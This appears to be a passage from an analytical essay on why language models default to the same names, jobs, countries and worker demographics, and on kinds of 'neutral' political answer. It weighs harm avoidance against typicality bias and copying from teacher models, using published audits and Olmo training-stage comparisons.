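Typicality bias, the tendency of judges to prefer familiar text, should lead to ordinary names and settings, but the results are nearly the reverse. "Elara" is so rare in the novels that its rate rounds to zero, and a model rewarded for sounding familiar ought to call its heroes Jack or Sarah. A lighthouse keeper may still feel familiar in the kind of gentle fable that "Tell me a story" calls for, even if lighthouses are rare in fiction as a whole. If so, Olmo's base model should already favour lighthouses when given the opening of such a fable, which would be easy to check. Typicality bias in human judges also could have had little effect on Olmo 3 Think, because the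 developers chose the preferred DPO answers by which model wrote them, and the judge in the RL stage was itself a language model.

The reuse of text written by other models explains more of the evidence. Two models wrote Olmo 3 Think's SFT examples. DeepSeek R1 answered the chat and safety prompts, and QwQ-32B answered the prompts with precise instructions. If these models, or the model that wrote the preferred DPO answers, already favoured lighthouses, the habit would appear in every data set they helped to write. This would explain why the core words are common in both the safety set and the instruction-following set, and why "Elara" is much more common in the post-training stories than in text written by people. When May tried "tell me a story" on several chatbots, DeepSeek was among those that often began with a lighthouse, a clockmaker or an explorer.

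This explanation predicts that a model's most common names, jobs and settings will resemble those of the models that wrote its training examples. A researcher could test this by asking R1 and QwQ-32B for 1,000 stories each and checking whether Elara appears as often as in Olmo's stories. If the two models write mostly about lighthouses when a request gives no details, Olmo could have learned the habit by imitation, without any preference for safe stories.

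However, borrowing doesn't explain where the lighthouse story originated, because some model must have produced it before the others copied it. Harm avoidance may have shaped that model's stories, and Olmo could then have learned a safe default from examples alone, without any penalty. The training data of the commercial models is private, so nobody outside the companies can trace the story back any further.

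### Clockmakers, keepers and bakers

The jobs are the most suggestive evidence for harm avoidance. Besides the core words, the models' common occupations include blacksmith, innkeeper, restorer, collector and caretaker. Hamilton and Mimno describe the setting as idyllic and pre-modern. Soldiers, police officers, priests and bankers are all subjects of current arguments, unlike a clockmaker in an unnamed village. A lighthouse keeper usually lives alone, so there are few opportunities for sex or violence, and the writer never has to decide the neighbours' identities or politics. *Experimental Narratives* found a similar omission in stories with a very different theme, artificial humans. Apart from the choice of names, the models' stories didn't mention race or ethnicity.

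But dentists, accountants and bus drivers are inoffensive too, and none is a core word, so avoiding offence doesn't explain why a model would prefer a clockmaker to a dentist. The mayor is a politician, though a village mayor in a fable rarely belongs to a party.

The models also overuse some core jobs far more than others. "Baker" is about 8 times as common in their stories as in published novels, "librarian" about 13 times, "keeper" about 200 times and "clockmaker" roughly 1,000 times. These jobs are about equally harmless, so something other than harmlessness must explain most of the difference.

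Readers also expect old-fashioned jobs in fairy tales, and a request to "tell me a story" may prompt a model to write one. These jobs suit very short fiction too, because a lone keeper with a lamp and a secret provides a character, a setting and a plot in one sentence. A model could learn to use them from examples that judges liked for their neatness.

To separate harmlessness from the other reasons models might favor these jobs, researchers could ask people to rate the sensitivity of the 345 occupations on Hamilton and Mimno's longer list, without telling them how often the models use each one. If harm avoidance matters, the less sensitive jobs should be more overused, even among jobs that are equally common in fairy tales. Researchers could test this more directly by retraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model without safety prompts and counting how many of its stories still have a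 lighthouse. Those prompts make up about 4% of its SFT examples and 6% of its DPO pairs.

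## Example countries and places

Countries are a better test of harm avoidance than lighthouse keepers, because some countries are much more contentious than others. If harm avoidance shapes these choices, models should choose contentious countries less often, especially when the subject is politics.

### Questions that leave the place open

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested eight models released in 2024 and 2025 on 1,320 short questions about culture, such as "What traditional dances exist?" and "What political protests are common?" Each prompt told the model to be brief and to choose the place itself. GPT-5.1 drafted the questions, 20 on each of 66 subjects, and the researchers removed repetitions and any mention of a real place. They then had the questions translated into 23 more languages and gave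 each model all 31,680 versions. GPT-4o-mini listed up to five countries mentioned in each answer, and a hand check of 264 answers found it was right 98% of the time.

The models mostly chose a country where the language of the prompt is official. Such countries account for 66% of answers on average, ranging from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese. This default is sensible, since a person who writes in Greek may well want to hear about Greece. Japan and the United States were the most common choices among the other countries.

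| | Share about countries where the language is official | Other mentions: Japan | Other mentions: United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
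| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

Japan's total is about 13,300 mentions and that of the United States about 9,500. India and China follow with about 3,900 each.

The paper's title overstates the result a little. Two of the eight models named the United States more often than Japan, and one named them equally often. Of the 23 languages other than Japanese, Japan was named more often than the United States in 12 and less often in 11, which include Hausa, Amharic, Assamese and other languages with little text online. Across all languages, Japan came up about five times per hundred prompts.

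The preference is much stronger in English, where Japan comes up 27 times per hundred prompts and the United States 19 times. GPT-5.1 favored Japan far more heavily when prompted with "Name a country, please", giving it in 84% of replies. Unlike a question about dances or rivers, that prompt gives a model no reason to choose one place over another.

### What changed after pretraining

To find out when the preference appears, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put the English questions to eight open base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Base models need examples of the format, so their prompt included two sample answers that each named a country and described its religion. If a base model repeated one of those countries, the researchers counted the question as unanswered.

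Llama-3.1-8B's outputs included 109 different places before instruction tuning and 174 after it, yet their normalised entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.66. Many more places appeared occasionally after tuning, but mentions of Japan rose from 164 to 407 and mentions of the United States from 144 to 391.

Part of that fall may be automatic. The paper describes the score as a measure of evenness, which suggests that it divides by the logarithm of the number of places seen. If so, converting the scores back shows that Llama's effective number of places fell from about 39 to 30, while it rose for both Gemma 2 models, from 24 to 33 and from 29 to 40. So tuning probably narrowed the choice of places in six of the eight pairs and widened it in two.

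The averages for the eight pairs show which countries gained.

| Mentions per 1,320 questions | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 148 | 341 |
| United States | 299 | 343 |
| India | 146 | 92 |
| China | 70 | 97 |
| France | 53 | 23 |
| Russia | 26 | 3 |
| Unanswered | 243 | 13 |

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that tuning concentrates answers on Japan and the United States. Their figures support this better for Japan. The tuned models answered many more questions, which alone raises the number of mentions. Per hundred answered questions, mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26. Japan gained in all eight pairs of base and tuned models, but mentions of the United States fell in four, including all three Qwen pairs. China's average rose only because the tuned Qwen models, which come from a Chinese company, named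 it nearly five times as often as their base versions did.

The OLMo checkpoints allow a closer look.

| | Japan: base, SFT, final | United States: base, SFT, final |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 35, 395, 478 | 186, 212, 171 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 35, 453, 386 | 186, 213, 289 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64, 130, 163 | 97, 520, 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61, 361, 221 | 216, 390, 368 |

Most of the change came at SFT, where Olmo 3 Think also lost most of its variety on other tasks. The Olmo 3 base model left 608 questions unanswered, but this can't explain a tenfold rise in mentions of Japan. SFT has no penalties, so any harm avoidance at this stage would have to come from cautious example answers.

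The Olmo 3 models may have picked up their preference for Japan from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, the teacher models for Think's SFT examples. In the eight-model comparison, DeepSeek's model named Japan about twice as often as the United States, and Qwen's named it nearly four times as often. Those models are later than the two teachers, so this is only a hint, but asking the teachers the same 1,320 questions would test it. OLMo 2 7B, which was trained on different examples, came to favour the United States instead.

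### When the model assumes a country

Another study from April 2026, *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues), found that models default to the United States. It tested 32 models with LocQA, a set of 44 factual questions in 12 languages. The questions don't name a country, but their answers depend on it, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" and "When does the fiscal year start?"

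The researchers measured American bias in the 11 languages other than English as

bias = share of replies that include the US answer − share expected from local facts

The second term allows for coincidences. For instance, the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a reply of "21" to a question in Indonesian may be correct. On average, 50% of replies included the US answer, compared with an expected 26%, for a bias of 0.24. Falcon 3 scored about 0 and Grok 4 scored 0.42.

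Most of these replies still gave a fact that was correct for at least one of the countries in question. In 17.5% of all replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one without being asked. In another 8.7%, it picked the local option that matched the American answer, such as giving 911 as the emergency number in Spanish, which is right for Mexico and wrong for Spain. In only 6.5% did it give just the American fact when that was wrong for every country in question.

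Instruction-tuned models had a stronger American bias than their base versions but were fairer among countries that share a language, such as Spain and Bolivia. Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute both changes to the tuned models' tendency to list several answers. The increase in valid answers per reply correlated strongly with the increase in American bias (0.95). Its correlation with the improvement in fairness was weaker (0.47) and could be due to chance.

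The paper suggests in passing that alignment may favour a generic, "conceivably 'safe', homogeneity". But a reply that lists the emergency numbers of several countries is a hedged answer rather than a safe default. Not knowing the reader's country would explain the list, and having many American users would explain why it so often includes the United States.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. LocQA could hardly have found a default to Japan, because it doesn't count answers for Japan when the question is in another language. For example, one Korean reply about telephone codes listed those of South Korea, the United States and Japan, but the scoring recorded only the American code as an intrusion.

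The tasks also differ, because LocQA's questions make a model guess where the user is, while Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked models to pick an interesting place to describe. A person might likewise assume that a stranger online is American but still choose Japan for a talk on etiquette.

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for this distinction in *The Culture Within*. They described everyday situations to three models, such as a guest handing a birthday present to the host, and asked what the person should do. When they named no country, the models' advice matched documented customs in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than customs elsewhere. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

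Arif and colleagues also compared each model's internal state just before it answered, with and without a country's name in the prompt. Of the 75 countries, adding "the United States" changed that state least in all three models, which suggests it may already have been their default. The tuned version of one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, named Japan slightly more often than the United States when told to choose a place.

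### What people choose

People have favourite countries too. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025), 100 American crowdworkers each wrote a short paragraph about a country that had achieved a lot of success in recent years. Six models each did the same task 100 times.

Among the people, 47% chose a country in Asia, 21% one in North America and 8% one in Africa. The models favored Asia even more than the people did. Between 57% and 100% of each model's paragraphs were about Asia, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro ever chose an African country. Part of this preference presumably comes from the words "success in recent years", which suit fast-growing Asian economies. Arunasalam and colleagues report regions, not countries, so we can't tell how often anyone chose Japan.

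When asked for ten famous Olympic swimmers, however, the same models favoured North Americans. Asians made up 28% of the swimmers that people named, a higher share than for any model. If the models had favoured Asian examples in the earlier task because those seemed inoffensive, they should have favoured them here too, since no swimmer's nationality is likely to upset anyone. A simpler explanation is that they gave the best-known examples for each task.

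### Testing whether Japan is a safe choice

If models choose Japan to avoid controversy, they should choose it most often on the most controversial topics. The questions about politics cover free expression, human rights, colonial history and systems of government, all of which can easily cause offense. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues ranked the countries for each of 11 broad topics, pooling the models and languages and excluding countries where the prompt's language is official.

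The result is the opposite of what we would expect from avoidance. Japan ranks in the top two on every topic except politics and history, where it falls to third and fourth, and China stands out on politics. A model avoiding controversy would be unlikely to pick China to illustrate free expression or protest.

This counts against the idea that models generally turn to Japan to avoid sensitive subjects, but it doesn't rule out a weaker effect. Places known for protests are relevant answers to a question about protests, and this could outweigh a preference for safe countries. The ranking also doesn't measure what the models wrote about each country, and a model can name China and then describe it blandly.

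A better test would compare base and tuned models topic by topic. If tuning raised Japan's share more on politics than on food, avoidance would still be a plausible cause, even with Japan in third place. The researchers already have the English answers needed to check this.

The drop in mentions of Russia fits avoidance better. In the table of base and tuned models, its mentions fell by 88%, compared with 57% for France. The gap is similar in the five pairs that don't come from Qwen, where Russia went from an average of 36 mentions to 3 and France from 61 to 20. A model that avoids sensitive topics might leave Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine.

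The results by language show the same pattern. When the prompt was in Russian, only 36% of answers were about a country where Russian is official. The equivalent figure was 70% for German and 59% for Japanese, which both have about as much text online as Russian. Japan was the most common other country in the Russian answers, with 13 mentions per hundred prompts.

Other results make it doubtful that the models avoid contentious countries in general. In the same five pairs, mentions of China fell by 68% and mentions of France by 67%, though China is much more contentious. In Olmo 3 7B Instruct, mentions of Russia rose from 7 to 27. In Chinese, models still named Japan more than any other foreign country, about 20 times per hundred prompts, even though the memory of the Japanese invasion makes Japan a sensitive subject for Chinese readers. This could happen if the models avoided what offends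 English-speaking readers, but not if they adapted to Chinese readers.

Even if training discourages mentions of Russia, this explains little of Japan's rise. On average, Russia lost 23 mentions per 1,320 questions and Japan gained 193. If a cut-off removed Russia, Japan would receive only a few of Russia's mentions.

### Fame, training data and wording

Models also often give the same examples for topics that could hardly offend anyone. Janowicz and colleagues describe a study, *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (2026), that asked 11 language models for examples of about 300 kinds of place. All 11 consistently named the San Diego Zoo when asked for a zoo. Ten named the Everglades for a wetland, and eight mostly named Paris for a city.

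Fame is the obvious explanation for why the models all name the San Diego Zoo and the Everglades, since other zoos and swamps would be equally safe examples. Models from different developers can therefore choose the same example for reasons other than harm avoidance, so their shared preference for Japan isn't evidence of harm avoidance.

A country's fame presumably affects a model's outputs through the training data. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, measured the probability that ten older base models gave to each of 127 countries after phrases like "I live in". GPT-2 gave Canada nine times the probability it gave Pakistan, although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

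The researchers then compared the probabilities that GPT-NeoX, one of the ten models, gave each country with the country's number of English speakers and with how often the training data mentioned it. Their score adds up the shortfall for every country the model underestimates by more than a factor of three, so 0 means it underestimates no country by that much. The score was 0.46 against English speakers but only 0.08 against mentions in the training data, so the model had largely reproduced the frequencies in its data.

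LocQA shows a similar pattern in newer models. Among countries that share a language, those with more speakers were better represented, and the logarithm of population explained 41% of the differences. Honduras and Nicaragua came up less often than their share of the Spanish answers would predict, while Spain and Mexico came up more often.

Training data explains the base models well, but it can't by itself explain why Japan rose relative to the United States and India after post-training. In the eight pairs, the base models named the United States twice as often as Japan, and Japan about as often as India. The post-trained models named Japan about as often as the United States and nearly four times as often as India. Something in post-training favoured Japan in particular, because an effect that only made common answers more common, as typicality bias does, should have widened the United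 States' lead over Japan.

Models seem to favour a country that is well known for the subject of the question. The United States led on geography and the economy, Greece stood out on beliefs and France on history, and South Korea came third on media and entertainment. Many of the other questions are about food, crafts, manners and festivals, for which Japan is famous worldwide. Tuned models are better at answering the question they are given, so they may match the country to the subject more closely than base models do. This would explain Japan's gain. It also explains why China does well on politics, which harm avoidance does not explain.

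GPT-5.1 drafted the questions, which may have added to Japan's lead because the model's own default country is often Japan. The researchers removed place names, but a question can suit Japan without naming it. Testing questions written by people from a range of countries would show how much of Japan's lead depends on who wrote them.

Models' default answers to "Name a country, please" differ even between models from the same company. Janowicz and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 answered Brazil in 190 of 200 replies, while GPT-5 mostly answered Japan and gave Brazil only four times. The prompt has no subject, so matching the country to the subject can't explain these answers. Harm avoidance doesn't explain the switch either, because both countries are inoffensive choices. Only OpenAI has the training data needed to find the cause.

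## Who appears when models invent workers

When a user asks for a story about a nurse or an engineer, the model is left to choose the worker's gender and race, which are sensitive categories. If training steers models away from these categories, the effect should appear in the workers they invent. Some audits have found few minority characters, and others have found women in most of the jobs.

### Silence, omission and compensation

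Suppose a fifth of real plumbers belong to one ethnic group, and three models each write 1,000 stories about a plumber. The first model rarely mentions anyone's ethnicity, which is silence. The second usually mentions it but almost never places the plumber in this group, which is omission. The third places most of its plumbers in the group, which is over-representation. Over-representation counts as compensation only if it comes from an effort to correct a known bias.

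| | Stories that mention ethnicity | Plumbers from the group | Share of all stories | Share where mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 50 | 10 | 1% | 20% |
| Omission | 900 | 18 | 1.8% | 2% |
| Over-representation | 900 | 540 | 54% | 60% |

The group's share of all stories is the fraction of stories that mention ethnicity multiplied by the group's share of those stories. The third column is almost the same for a model that rarely mentions ethnicity and one that mentions it but leaves out the group. The last column distinguishes the two, but on its own it makes the first model look perfectly representative, although 95% of that model's stories mention no ethnicity. An audit should therefore record how often outputs mention a trait before computing each group's share of the outputs that do.

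Few audits measure both how often models leave a worker's gender unstated and which gender they choose when they state it. Some ask for a full name or make the model fill in a form, which leaves it little room to omit gender. Others discard stories in which the character's gender is unclear.

In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund examined stories that models wrote in Swedish and English and found that dominant identities were often the default. They also suggest that models' safety features may treat discussing identity as "inappropriate". This suggestion is close to the avoidance claim, but blocking a discussion of identity is different from leaving identity out of an ordinary story.

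### Few minority names in 2023

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) tested five models widely used in 2023, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. Their 100 prompts asked for very short stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships. Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times, producing 500,000 texts in total.

The researchers estimated race from first names, mainly using the records of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their race. If 88% of voters named John are White, each John in a story counts as 0.88 of a White character. In stories where neither character had power over the other, an estimated 71 to 84% of characters were White, depending on the model and the type of story.

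Shieh and colleagues then divided each group's share of characters by its share of the US population. In stories about work, the median ratio across the models was 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters, 0.66 for Pacific Islanders and 1.34 for White characters. The first two groups were therefore rarer in the stories than in the population, while White characters were more common.

This method can't distinguish leaving out minority groups from not mentioning race. It assigns John a race even if a hundred-word story about him never mentions one. A model that called every character John and never mentioned race would score 88% White. Reusing a few common names can therefore look like leaving out minority groups, even though it may have nothing to do with race.

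Stories with unequal roles provide better evidence about avoidance. In the school stories, the name Maria appeared 550 times when the characters were equals. When one student was a star and the other was struggling, Maria was the star 364 times and the struggling student 13,580 times. A model avoiding anything likely to offend would be unlikely to give a typically Latina name mostly to the weaker student. The models could readily produce minority names, but did so mostly in roles that fit a stereotype.

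### More women in most jobs

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta for the opening of a story about a worker in each of 106 occupations. They ran each request 75 times per model, each time in a new conversation. The prompt required the main character's full name, and software inferred the character's gender from that name. Its labels matched human labels for 98.8% of a sample of 3,000 stories.

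Across the ten models, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men made up that share in only 5. For most models, between 65% and just over 80% of all characters were women. The models also often chose women for jobs that people rate as neutral or slightly masculine, such as lawyer.

The models raised women's share in general but kept the jobs in roughly the order that stereotypes would predict. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by their share of male characters, then compared that ranking with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems and with American labour statistics. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement with the ratings ranged from 0.46 to 0.74. Agreement with the labour statistics was lower for every model, at 0.34 to 0.66.

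### Balanced averages and fixed types

An average over many jobs can look balanced even if, within each job, a model always produces the same kind of person. In this invented example, three models write 100 stories about each of four workers.

| Women per 100 stories | Fixed types | Strong leanings | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Teacher | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Engineer | 0 | 20 | 50 |
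| Mechanic | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| All stories | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Effective number of genders per job | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Cramér's V | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

All three models write about roughly as many women as men, but the first never writes about a male nurse or a female engineer. Cramér's V measures how closely two traits, here job and gender, are associated. It ranges from 0, when a person's job gives no information about their gender, to 1, when gender can be predicted perfectly from the job.

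Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, found that real models are often close to the first column. They had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium invent American workers in 41 occupations. Each model produced 10,000 profiles per occupation, except DeepSeek V3.1, which produced 1,000. Each profile was a form with fields for gender and ethnicity, so the models had to specify both.

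The researchers calculated the share of profiles in each occupation that had the most common gender, and did the same for race and ethnicity. The table gives the median share across occupations.

| | Most common gender | Most common race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |

In a typical occupation, DeepSeek's model gave every worker the same gender. The average entropy of gender within an occupation was between 0.15 and 0.45 bits, compared with 0.66 in the real workforce. Gemini's average entropy for race was 1.26 bits, close to the real figure of 1.32, but even Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers and 96% of cooks Hispanic.

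Averaged over occupations and models, the share of White workers among those the models invented was 31 percentage points below the real figure, and the share of Black workers was 9 points below. The share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high and that of Asian workers 12 points too high. The differences add up to −11 instead of zero because American labour statistics can count one person as both White and Hispanic, while the models nearly always chose a single label. This double counting could account for about a third of the shortfall in White workers. It doesn't explain the shortfall in Black workers, who were nearly absent from the models' output for many occupations.

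The result for women is less clear. Van der Linden and colleagues report that women were modestly over-represented on average, but the regression for all four models together puts women 6 points below their real share in a typical occupation. The pattern is clearer where a model reversed an occupation's majority gender. This happened in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and in 20 of those the model made a mostly male occupation mostly female. For example, women are 23% of American chefs but were 59% to 100% of the invented chefs, depending on the model.

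The opposite problem, a balance too exact to be random, appears in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025). With the study's method for reducing bias, Claude wrote about exactly 12 women and 12 men in 21 of 25 occupations. If each character's gender had been an independent coin flip, only about 4 occupations would have come out exactly even. The genders were being balanced within each batch, which might not help a user who asks for a single story.

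A model asked for diverse people can produce a varied list that still matches ethnicity to occupation in predictable ways. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) had 12 models brainstorm "diverse" profiles, 20 at a time, until they had 10,000 from each model. They measured the link between traits with a rescaled version of Cramér's V, on which anything above 1 counts as very high. For ethnicity and occupation, GPT-4o scored 0.80 and the newer GPT-5 scored 1.37. These scores don't measure how often a model repeats its default, because each reply contained a list and the researchers removed duplicate profiles.

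### From avoidance to an approved answer

Models went from omitting minorities in 2023 to over-representing several groups by 2026, but some of that change probably comes from the way researchers asked. GPT-4 models appear in both of the audits that measured race. In the stories, they mostly used names that are common among White Americans, as the other 2023 models did. When GPT-4 had to fill in an ethnicity, the share of White workers was about 24 percentage points below their actual share in a typical occupation. The two versions may not have been identical, and the first audit compared its results with the whole population instead of the workforce. Still, a model could easily name a character Sarah when the prompt doesn't ask about race and choose "Hispanic" when a form requires an answer.

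Gemini made 78% of its engineers women, when the real figure is 15%. The simplest form of the avoidance claim doesn't explain this, because a penalty on mentioning sensitive categories would lead a model to leave gender out. The over-representation looks more like the result of training towards an approved answer. The motive could still be to avoid offence, since readers may be less likely to complain of sexism if the engineer is a woman. In that case, the female engineer would be a safe default even though the model mentions her gender every time.

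An approved answer can narrow outputs as much as silence does, because a reward model scores one story at a time. It can prefer a woman to a man in a particular story, but it has no way of registering that half the engineers are already women. Suppose a model starts with the real share of 15%, and stories about female engineers earn a slightly higher reward. The reward formula, which multiplies each starting probability by exp(β × reward) and then rescales, gives these results at β = 10:

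| Reward advantage | Women among engineers | Effective number of genders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 1.5 |
| 0.17 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | 78% | 1.7 |
| 0.60 | 99% | 1.1 |

A small advantage makes the outputs more varied, and a larger one replaces one default with another.

The same formula can reproduce the finding that the share of women rose while the ranking of jobs by that share stayed the same. A fixed reward advantage multiplies the odds of a female character by the same factor in every job. If the odds triple, a job with 2% women goes to about 6%, one with 50% goes to 75% and one with 90% goes to 96%. A correction aimed at the jobs with the lowest share of women would have changed the ranking.

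The fixed types could also arise from typicality bias, without any concern about offence. This bias raises probabilities to a power and rescales them. With the exponent of 6.7 from the earlier example, a job that starts with 60% women ends up with 94%, and one that starts with 40% ends up with 6%. But typicality bias can't turn a male majority into a female one, so the reversals require either a preference for female characters or a starting model that already favoured them.

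If both omission and over-representation count as signs of caution, almost no result could count against the avoidance claim. To be testable, the claim must predict which groups will gain. Training a model to avoid complaints should favor the groups whose absence from good jobs attracts the most criticism, and should reduce the most familiar stereotypes. The gains for women in engineering and software fit this prediction, but the results for race mostly don't. A model trained to avoid offending people about race should not underrepresent Black workers or make nearly every housekeeper Hispanic. All four models did both, and their share of Black workers in a typical occupation was about 11 points below the real share.

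### What training adds

None of the three main audits can identify the cause, because they compare finished models with outside statistics. Chen and colleagues come closest. They tested GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before RLHF was common, and found that 82% of its characters were men. They suggest that SFT and RLHF produced the later surplus of women. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text, any of which could have contributed to the change.

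Van der Linden and colleagues think Gemini's unusual results are consistent with an effort by Google to increase diversity. They cite Google's statement about its image generator, but that statement doesn't establish how the company trained the text model. They also argue that patterns shared by four companies' models point to common sources such as web text, though training models on one another's outputs could have the same effect.

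Open models allow a closer comparison of training stages. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) generated more than 3 million texts about 220 occupations with three versions of OLMo 7B, an early relative of Olmo 3. The base model under-represented women in most occupations. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) brought their share closer to the real one, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then raised it above the real share in most occupations.

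The DPO data came from UltraFeedback, the set of GPT-4's judgements. Words for men outnumbered words for women in both the preferred and the rejected answers, but the average imbalance was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Training on these pairs could therefore have taught the model to write about women more often. UltraFeedback is a general dataset, so this could happen without any training aimed at avoiding harm. Nobody has confirmed it by balancing the pairs and retraining the model.

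Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak repeated this kind of test on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026). They asked the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for stories about workers in 15 occupations. In most of these occupations, women already made up a larger share of the base model's characters than of real workers. The odds of a female character were 2.3 times the base model's after SFT, 2.8 times after DPO and 3.1 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model split a job evenly between men and women, those odds would mean 70%, 73% and 76% women. The margins of error for the three stages overlap, so the clearest finding is the rise at SFT.

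Gadhia and colleagues searched the SFT data for an explanation. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were linked to men. They conclude that neither finding explains the increase. But they linked occupations to gender using the users' requests, whereas SFT trains the model to imitate the answers. They also left out the earlier Think SFT stage, which Olmo 3 Instruct had already gone through. The model could still have learned to prefer women from examples they didn't search.

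Neither study of open models can rule out a change in how often the models leave a worker's gender unstated. Thaler and colleagues discarded texts that had no gendered words or had words for both genders, and Gadhia and colleagues calculated their odds without the stories in which the character's gender was unclear. Suppose a base model writes about 40 women, 40 men and 20 people of no stated gender, and the trained version writes about 40 women, 15 men and 45 people of no stated gender. Women's share of the gendered characters rises from 50% to 73%, although the number of women hasn't changed. The trained model would have become less likely to specify that a worker is a man, but the published odds would look the same as if it had started writing about women in place of men.

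## Viewpoints and the neutral answer

A reader may never notice that a model has written about a plumber without mentioning ethnicity, but a user who asks a political question will usually notice if the model takes no side. A neutral answer seems like the safe default because political opinion is a sensitive category. However, several kinds of answer can pass for neutral, including one that isn't.

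### Four answers that can sound neutral

Suppose a user asks whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote in national elections. A model could decline to take sides and reply only that voters must decide, but the user would learn nothing about the issue. It could instead explain that supporters say many 16-year-olds work and pay tax, while opponents doubt that they have enough experience.

It could also take a middle position, such as letting 16-year-olds vote only in local elections. People on both sides may reject this position even though it sounds moderate, and the user hasn't heard either side's reasons. Or the model could take one side while sounding neutral, by giving three detailed arguments for the change and then adding that "some critics have concerns".

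The difference between variety within a reply and variety across replies matters a great deal here. The table describes five invented models that each answer the voting question 100 times.

| What the model does | Positions explained in each reply | Effective number of different replies |
|---|---|---|
| Declines every time | 0 | 1 |
| Surveys both sides every time | 2 | 1 |
| Proposes the same compromise every time | 1 | 1 |
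| Argues for the same side every time | 1 | 1 |
| Argues for either side, half the time each | 1 | 2 |

A model that always gives the same balanced survey has no more variety across its replies than one that always argues for the same side, even though users of the first model hear both views. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Think lost 78% of its variety on questions about contested values. This loss could mean that the model became one-sided or that it started listing the same considerations every time, since either change would reduce the distance between replies.

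### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could reflect the fact that people disagree.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so if 70% of that population opposes letting 16-year-olds vote, 70% of the model's replies do too.

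The balanced survey meets the Overton standard but not the distributional one. A distributionally pluralistic model would help a researcher simulating an opinion poll, but it would give an ordinary user one side of the argument at random. Neither standard requires a model to be steerable. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the three proposals as still largely theoretical.

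In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a standard for a single reply called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on both sides. Suppose 80% of one side and 50% of the other approve of one answer, 65% of each side approve of a second, and 20% of each side approve of a third that says almost nothing. The second answer is the most neutral by this definition. An evasive answer like the third would usually fail because few people on either side would approve of it.

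Stray rejects some simpler definitions of neutrality. A model trained to have no effect on what people believe would have to lie to stop them from changing their minds. Accuracy isn't enough either, because a model can mislead people using only true statements.

Counting the two sides separately matters because people with different politics rate the same text differently. Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's replies to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the replies' emotional awareness about 27% higher than liberals did. Raters disagreed on 85% of the replies. A developer who pooled such ratings could end up with an answer that only the larger group considers balanced.

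### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

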